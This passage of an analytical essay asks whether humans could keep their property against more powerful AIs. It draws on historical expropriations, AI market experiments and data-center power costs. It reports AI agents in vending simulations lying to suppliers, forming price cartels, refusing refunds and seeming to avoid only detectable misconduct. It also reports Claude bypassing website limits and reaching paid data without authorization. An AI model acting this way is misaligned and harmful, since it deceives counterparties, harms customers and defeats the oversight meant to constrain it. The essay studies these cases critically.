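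The Cherokees had done most of what Jefferson asked. They had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. In 1838 the army marched them west anyway, and thousands died. This is a hard case for Assadi's view that weaker owners are safe once they share a legal system with stronger ones. He could reply that the Cherokees were a separate nation whose members mostly couldn't vote, so they were never fully part of that legal system.

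Removal also probably wasn't a mistake for the people who wanted it. Planters used the land to grow cotton with enslaved workers, and cotton became the country's leading export. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (2022) notes that many accounts of American growth put land and natural resources at its center, and criticizes them for saying little about how settlers got the land. Assadi doesn't estimate the cost of the later wars, so he hasn't shown that removal lost money overall.

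A more serious problem for his argument is that white Americans kept buying farms and building railroads while the government took land from tribes. If robbing one group makes everybody fear being next, they should have stopped investing. They continued because they could see that the government was not taking land from citizens like themselves. A rule that protects only one kind of owner can evidently last for generations if everyone can tell the kinds apart, as they easily could with humans and AIs.

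In some ways, people facing AIs are better placed than the tribes were. Diseases from Europe had devastated the tribes, and settlers kept arriving from countries the tribes didn't control. People today own the chips, power plants and companies that AIs depend on, and they write the laws. AIs might also be content with deserts or space, whereas settlers wanted the fertile valleys where the tribes lived.

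### Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the conquerors. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many tools and skills over time. He says the British found no authorities to negotiate with, killed many of the Tasmanians in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. He stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

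Historians dispute the claim that nobody could negotiate. Henry Reynolds, in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), argues that the fighting ended with an agreement. In the early 1830s the governor's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, traveled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded the remaining bands to leave for Flinders Island. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country freely and that the colony had not kept its promises. Of the roughly 200 people who went to the settlement, fewer than 50 were alive when it closed in 1847. Other Aboriginal people survived elsewhere, and families descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters still live in the region.

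If Reynolds is right, Tasmania counts against the hope that an AI would trade with people because it can talk to them. The two sides could talk, and they apparently struck a bargain, but the weaker side could not enforce it. The colonists also had little reason to want Aboriginal workers, because Britain was sending them convicts. They wanted the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted, and filled that land with sheep.

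### Princes and taxpayers

Conquerors have often found it more useful to keep local owners in place than to remove them. Assadi says that Mexico was easier to govern because Aztec royalty became Spanish nobles. In India, several hundred princes kept their thrones under the British, and their states covered about two fifths of the country.

The British did try to take more between 1848 and 1856, when Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and then the large kingdom of Awadh, whose ruler he accused of misrule. A huge rebellion broke out in 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the rights of the remaining princes, and annexation largely stopped. This is good evidence for Assadi's mechanism, because the seizures alarmed other owners and the stronger party backed down.

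But the British had strong reasons to back down. They had few officials in a country of well over 200 million people, and princes could collect taxes, keep order and supply soldiers for them. AIs that can copy themselves would not be short of administrators, and people might not be able to threaten them with anything like the rebellion of 1857.

Assadi also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the farmers of northern China and turn their fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser, persuaded them to spare the farmers because taxing them would bring in more than the grass and horses were worth. The story may give Yelü too much credit, but an AI would face a similar choice between taxing people and replacing them.

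### Starving next to a market

People can also lose access to food even when everyone respects property rights. Between 1876 and 1878, drought and famine killed more than five million people in India. Merchants exported grain throughout, and wheat shipments to Britain reached a record of about 320,000 tons in 1877–78. Much of the government accepted the exports because it believed that interfering with the grain trade would make shortages worse. In Madras, officials cut the daily ration for laborers on relief projects to about a pound of grain.

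The economist Amartya Sen explained how this can happen in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He used the term "entitlements" for all the food a person can obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from the state. A landless farm laborer has only their work to sell. If food prices quadruple while wages rise by a quarter, a day's pay buys 69% less food than before, and the laborer may starve even when there is plenty of food nearby.

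Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people by his estimate. He calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But many people could no longer afford food. War spending had created a boom in Calcutta, where the government and large employers supplied workers in essential industries with cheap rice. Rural laborers, fishermen and barbers had to buy at higher prices with incomes that had hardly grown or had collapsed. Critics such as the historian Mark Tauger think that a plant disease destroyed more of the rice crop than Sen's figures show. But a shortage alone would not explain why the deaths were concentrated among people with little to sell.

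The Bengal famine of 1943, which Sen called a "boom famine", is the closest historical match to the fear that AIs could legally outbid people for land and energy. But AIs could be harder to compete with than the workers of Calcutta, whose demand for rice was limited by how much they could eat.

The Indian evidence also shows that markets can save lives. In *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson (2010) compared districts of colonial India before and after railroads reached them. Before a railroad arrived, a year of poor rain led to many more deaths. The effect was much weaker afterward, because trade made local incomes and food supplies less dependent on local rain. Trade can therefore protect people from a bad harvest as long as they still have something others will pay for.

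Where people had nothing to sell, they needed help from the state. Sen later argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine, because a government that wants to be reelected can't ignore starving voters. Preventing a famine is also fairly cheap, since it usually means supporting a small part of the population for a year or two. If AIs permanently outbid people for land, governments would have to support far more people indefinitely.

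### Owners who were no longer needed

Some groups have kept much of their property long after losing power. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain, and many heads of these families sat in the House of Lords. The Lords lost their veto over most laws in 1911, and the top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% by 1949. Yet Guy Shrubsole, in *Who Owns England?* (2019), estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England. They lost a great deal, mostly through taxes and sales, but stayed rich.

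Other groups did worse. In the 1870s Japan's new government drafted an army of commoners and no longer needed the samurai, whose hereditary pay took about a third of its revenue. In 1876 it forced them to exchange this pay for bonds that gave most of them a much lower income, and inflation then reduced the bonds' value. A samurai revolt failed the following year.

India's princes are an even closer match for Assadi's example of Alaska, which the other states could rob by amending the Constitution. When independent India absorbed the princely states in the late 1940s, it promised the former rulers tax-free pensions and wrote the promise into its constitution. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution to stop the payments. The princes kept their palaces and private fortunes, but a majority had cancelled a constitutional promise to a small group it no longer needed. Other property owners in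 India had little reason to think they would be next.

Retired people seem more secure than any of these groups. Family ties protect them, and they also have many votes, which the princes lacked.

These examples are skewed towards aristocrats who kept their estates, because those whom revolutions ruined or killed have left fewer traces. The British families also had time to move money into other investments, and they remained citizens with access to the courts. People who lived off their property in an AI economy would need similar protection for much longer.

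### War Communism

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins the economy comes from Soviet Russia. Under the policy of War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and banned private trade. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds. The population of Moscow and Petrograd fell by almost 60%. Lenin gave up the policy in 1921 and let peasants sell their surplus again.

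Expropriation didn't cause all of this, because Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison's *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011) reconstructs Russia's national income and finds that the economy held up better during the First World War than historians had thought, and did correspondingly worse in the civil war. That timing is consistent with Assadi's explanation, but War Communism and the civil war happened together, so national totals can't separate their effects.

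Taking peasants' grain discourages them from planting. But if people in an AI economy did no work and only collected rent, taking their land would not make them produce less.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a better test of that case. Under American occupation, the government forced landlords to sell it most of the land they rented out, then sold that land cheaply to the tenants who farmed it. Inflation soon made the payments to landlords almost worthless. Farm production grew in the following years. Taking property from idle owners can therefore leave an economy intact if everybody who does the work feels secure. Assadi would reply that working AIs expect to be idle owners one day, but Japan's tenants presumably hoped to grow old as landowners too, and they still accepted the land.

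### Does trade prevent violence?

Salib and Goldstein cite several studies to support their claim that trade would make war between humans and AIs less likely. One of these, Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), compares South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports with other towns. Muslim merchants had links to markets across the Indian Ocean that Hindus could not easily copy or seize, so both groups gained by working together. Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were about a fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots as other towns, although the overseas trade that had made them rich had declined long before. Jha attributes this to local institutions that outlived the trade, such as organizations with members from both groups.

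This is encouraging because it suggests that habits of cooperation can outlast their original reason. But Jha's explanation depends on each side offering something the other couldn't replace, and an AI that could build its own workers could soon replace what humans offer. The two groups in the ports also needed the same homes, food and police, and neither could easily have wiped out the other.

Jha and Moses Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, ran an experiment before Israel's 2015 election. They gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks, without sending them any political messages. Compared with a control group, these voters shifted toward parties that favored the peace process. They also became more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Because the voters were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to people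 who already favored peace being more likely to invest.

The experiment shows that a financial stake can change how people see a conflict, but not that it restrains someone who would gain by winning. The voters had a few weeks of experience with small portfolios and were choosing between parties, not deciding whether to seize Palestinian companies. An AI that already understood the economic risks of war would have nothing to learn from owning shares, although it could still lose money on them.

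In *Globalization and Peace* (1999), Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider reviewed research on trade and war between countries. Salib and Goldstein report that about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, since countries that expect to fight may avoid trading with each other. Barbieri had earlier found that close economic ties could make armed disputes more likely.

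Studies of countries also leave out many of the weakest parties. Suppose ten small nations trade with a powerful neighbor, which then conquers five of them. A researcher who studies the survivors a century later will find five peaceful trading relationships and no wars. Most tribes in North America traded with Europeans, but they rarely appear in data on trade between states. The countries in the data can usually do serious harm to an attacker, so the data provide little evidence about trade with a party that could win with almost no harm to itself.

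## Experiments and market data: AI agents and data centers today

The historical cases all involve people dealing with people. AI agents now buy, sell and bargain too, and data centers compete with households for electricity, so researchers can test some of the predictions on AI at a small scale. Today's agents are far weaker than a superintelligence. Companies own them and train them to be helpful, and courts can make those companies pay for damage. Fair dealing by these agents is therefore weak evidence about how an AI nobody could punish would behave, but cheating is stronger evidence because it happens despite the training.

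### A year of selling snacks

The best-documented test is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that studies how well AI models run businesses. In the simulation, a model starts with $500 and has one year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts, so the test shows how it behaves when its task rewards only money.

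Models have become much better at this. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which used an earlier version of the test, found that every model had some runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules and rarely recovered. By September 2026, the best models were multiplying their starting money about thirtyfold. The table shows their average balances when running a machine alone, along with what *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reported about their conduct. Some of that conduct was in games against other models.

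| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

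Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had just refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which saved Opus 26% on every can.

### Does cheating pay?

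That lie was profitable, but the most profitable model in the table never lied. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, at running vending machines. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. On this evidence, a model doesn't need to cheat to succeed.

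Comparisons between Claude versions are less reassuring. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier versions and also performed worse. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and earned less than Opus 5. But new versions differ in many ways, so something other than honesty may have lowered the profits. A better experiment would give the same model different instructions about honesty and compare the results.

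The July games also had a way to report misconduct, but every report got the same automatic reply and nothing happened. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. This is the calculation in Thompson's zinc example, where an AI steals if stealing costs it less than the price. Opus had also recognized that price fixing could break American antitrust law, but it later proposed similar deals.

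Some models may cheat in simulations because nobody gets hurt, so their cheating may not predict what they would do in real markets. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip refunds because the customers were part of the simulation. But Fable also called price fixing unethical even in a simulation, then proposed it later in the same run, calling it market stabilization. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easy to detect, rather than whatever does the most harm. If that is right, the model's good behavior would depend on people's ability to catch it, and that ability would shrink as AIs became more capable.

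### Cartels that fall apart

In Andon Labs' competitive games, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, and they often use these emails to raise prices. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to competitors that had run short.

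In separate simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could control the rival's prices. An AI could use the same strategy on people who relied on it for food or power.

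AI sellers can raise prices even without talking to each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and they soon charged well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied a real market, German gas stations, where some stations appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where only two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

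Collusion matters here because competition between AIs is supposed to help people. If a loaf of bread costs $2 when AI sellers compete and $3 when they collude, collusion means someone on a fixed income can buy a third less bread, even though the sellers still respect everyone's property.

But the cartels were unstable. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the July games, by TechRepublic's count, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This fits Assadi's view that AIs will find it hard to trust one another's promises. But these models had only each other's emails to judge by, so the games don't show that the problem would persist if AIs had much better ways to check one another's intentions.

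### Bargaining on people's behalf

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, then traded for them. Each employee had a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene once the trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. They rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

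The researchers also ran three copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, they assigned each person Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 by coin toss. Opus completed about two more deals per person. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Someone who sold one item and bought another through Haiku would be about $5 worse off than through Opus, in a market where the average price was $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

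People hardly noticed the difference. Haiku's deals scored 4.06 for fairness and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a gap that could easily be chance. Using a stronger model helped people more than telling an agent to bargain hard, which made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

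The gap between Opus and Haiku is tiny compared with the gap between a person's adviser and a superintelligence, so people might lose far more on each trade without knowing it. But Haiku could refuse any offer that looked bad for the person it represented. The stronger agent got a larger share of the gains from trade but could not seize the goods. *Project Deal* is therefore good evidence that weaker traders get worse prices, but it did not test whether a stronger trader would respect their property if it had a choice.

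Weaker agents can also fall for tricks. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market in which AI customers find, question and pay businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool found the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Dishonest businesses could trick some of the weaker models into sending them every payment. A superintelligent seller could presumably reply first and find better tricks.

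Other experiments look at generosity. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept, so the first player can be selfish without consequence. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, had versions of ChatGPT play this and several other games and compared them with tens of thousands of people. ChatGPT tended to be more generous than the typical person. Across the games, it chose as if it cared about its partner's payoff as well as its own.

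The dictator game is closer to the case of a superintelligence than most market experiments are, because the recipient has no power. But ChatGPT was giving away imaginary money, and nobody had told it to make money. The vending machine models, whose only stated goal was a high bank balance, often refused refunds of a few dollars. So a model's generosity may depend on its assigned job. The ChatGPT study also used models from 2023, and training has changed a lot since then.

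### Shops with real customers

When models have run real shops, people have taken advantage of them more often than the reverse. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and lost money. That December, Claude ran a vending kiosk at the Wall Street Journal with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reported that it ordered a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up broke.

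Better models and tools later made Anthropic's office shop mostly profitable, although employees could still talk Claude, which ran it, into mistakes. They nearly persuaded it to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, until someone pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Claude's training to be helpful made it a poor shopkeeper. Telling a model to care only about its bank balance seems to fix this problem but leave the model with too little concern for others.

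The gap between simulated and real business is still wide. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google create and run real businesses. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. They included a service for printing funeral programs and one for checking building energy calculations. These results suggest that AIs are not yet about to accumulate a large share of the world's wealth by running companies on their own, though they don't prove that the models are incompetent, since new human businesses often lose money too.

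### Keeping to the rules on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases where Claude went beyond what it was supposed to do on real websites. It submitted forms it should not have, used a flaw in one organization's software, and reached data that normally required a fee or special access. Government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified them and said the effects were minimal.

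According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. It wasn't trying to get rich or harm anybody. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem doesn't require such motives, because an agent has reason to use any resource that helps with its task unless something makes using it not worthwhile.

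The cases involving fees are the closest to the zinc example. Claude got data without paying for it, but the owner still had the data and lost at most the fee. An AI that took land or electricity would leave the owner with less of it. We also can't tell from these cases how often Claude breaks rules, because the number of tasks it completed properly could be enormous.

Developers can reduce this behavior. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic was removing or fixing training exercises that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Anthropic also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized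 target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This is encouraging, and consistent with Astra's honesty in the vending machine test. But developers can correct only the behavior they find, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice one of Claude's submissions, which contained invented information. A superintelligence would presumably be better at finding workarounds and harder to catch, and its developers might not be able to switch off its internet access.

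### What an AI agent can sign and own

An AI agent can already make deals that bind a person or a company, but not the agent itself. Under the federal E-Sign Act of 2000 in the United States, a contract isn't invalid merely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Almost every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human reviews it. Courts would therefore have some law to apply, although Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for agents that trade on our behalf "simply don't exist yet". Anthropic's statement is true only of rules written for today's AI agents.

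Courts have already had to decide who answers for a program's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court dealt with software that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. The judges asked what the programmer had known when writing it. That test would be hard to apply to an AI whose programmers can't predict what it will do.

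American law doesn't recognize AI systems as legal persons, so they can't own land, shares or bank accounts. Utah and Idaho have also passed laws against AI personhood. During *Project Deal*, an Anthropic employee let Claude buy itself a gift, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf, but Claude has no legal claim to them.

An AI might still be able to control property without owning it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that lets software run it, and then resign as its last member, leaving the software in control of the company and its property. This might not work, because many states' laws dissolve a company that has gone 90 days without a member. A cruder method is to give an AI the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, since anyone with the key can spend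 what is in it. A court might find it hard to get the money back.

Because AIs can't own anything, nobody can yet test the claim by Salib, Goldstein and Assadi that giving AIs property would help to protect everyone else's property. Present law protects people differently. If an agent cheats them, they can sue a company that has money and wants to stay in business. That protection would disappear if the company lost control of the agent or the agent became stronger than the court.

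### Data centers and the demand for power

AI agents are still learning to run shops, but the data centers they run on already compete with people for electricity. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency expected this to more than double by 2030, growing almost 15% a year. At that pace, data centers would take about 30 years to use as much electricity as the whole world did in 2024. Not all of the electricity they use is for AI, since data centers also store photos and process bank payments.

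Data centers use a much larger share of electricity in some places. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. In Ireland they used 22% of electricity in 2024, more than all the country's urban homes. In January 2026 the US Energy Information Administration forecast that American electricity use would grow by 1% that year and 3% in 2027, largely because of big computing centers. American demand had barely grown for most of the previous two decades.

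### Scarcer power or unfair bills

Data centers can raise household electricity bills in two ways. They can make power scarcer, which raises its price for everyone. A utility can also spend money to serve a data center and charge other customers for part of that spending.

The clearest example of scarcity comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price for most of the region was $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $270 for the following year. A price cap held it to $329 and then $333 in the next two auctions. PJM calculated that without the cap, the price in the second of these, held in December 2025, would have been about $530.

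Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, estimated that existing and expected data centers added $23.1 billion to the cost of the last three of these auctions, or 49% of the total. That is about $115 a year for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Some of the expected data centers may never be built, and customers will then have paid higher prices because of forecast demand that never arrived.

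The effect is so large because an auction pays every power plant the same price. Suppose a grid has 100 units of capacity, households need 90 of them, and the price is $30 per unit. Households pay $2,700. If data centers need another 12 units and the price rises to $270, the households' bill rises to $24,300, although they use no more than before. The extra money goes to the owners of power plants. Land rents rise in a similar way, on a larger scale, in the growth models, except that people can build more power plants, given a few years.

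More demand for electricity doesn't always raise its price. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, found that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Much of a utility's spending goes on poles, wires and other things that cost the same however much power customers use. If these cost $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents. If a data center raises the total to 12 billion, that falls to just over 8 cents. This works while the grid has spare capacity. Once the utility has to build a lot of new equipment, added demand can raise prices instead, so past averages are a poor guide to the effects of very fast growth.

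Households can also be billed unfairly when power is plentiful. If a utility builds a $100 million connection for a data center and adds the cost to everyone's rates, households pay for equipment they don't need. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that utilities in seven PJM states passed on more than $4 billion of such connection costs to customers in 2024. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, argues that utilities also give data centers discounts in confidential contracts and recover the money from other customers.

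Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else. The state legislature's audit commission reported in December 2024 that existing rates divided costs fairly among customers. It still estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040, because the state would need many new power plants and lines.

### Rules that put households first

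Most new rules are meant to keep other customers from unfairly paying for data centers. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they ask for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative. Oregon passed a law that puts large data centers in their own class of customers, so that utilities can't charge households for the data centers' costs. Virginia's regulator approved a similar class for the state's largest utility, starting in 2027.

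These rules do little to ease the scarcity of power, because a data center that pays for its own wires still bids for the same power. PJM's price cap limits what households pay, but it also gives investors less reason to build power plants. The December 2025 auction fell short of the capacity PJM wanted. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants under 15-year contracts. If that worked, data centers would add to the supply of power as well as the demand.

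Texas and Ireland have gone further. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new users during an emergency so that homes keep their power. In December 2025, Ireland's regulator required new data centers to provide generators or batteries that can match their demand. The Texas law is a modest version of the reserved land in the growth models, because it gives people first claim on electricity in an emergency, however much others would pay for it.

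It works because data centers have owners who obey the law and a grid operator who can disconnect them. AIs that ran their own power plants would be harder to cut off. The electricity bills so far don't come close to threatening anyone's survival, but they show that machines can outbid people for a scarce input without stealing anything, and that governments can respond within a year or two. That response would be too slow if AI industry doubled every month, as in the faster scenarios for building in space.

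### Water and land

Water is a smaller problem at the national level. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion. The total is about 0.2% of the water the country takes from rivers, lakes and wells each year. Water use can still matter a great deal to a dry town with one large data center. Operators can use less water by cooling with air or sealed loops of liquid, but air cooling usually takes more electricity.

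Land shows more clearly how owners and non-owners can fare differently. In Loudoun County, Virginia, developers have paid millions of dollars an acre for data center sites. People who owned suitable land became rich, and taxes on data centers now supply more than a third of the county government's general revenue. A renter there who wants to buy a house has to compete with builders who could sell the same site to a technology company.

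In neighboring Prince William County, many homeowners agreed to sell so that developers could build a data center complex of about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. Other residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the project's approval because the county had not given the public proper notice of the hearings. The developers had to stop and appeal, even though they had far more money than their opponents.
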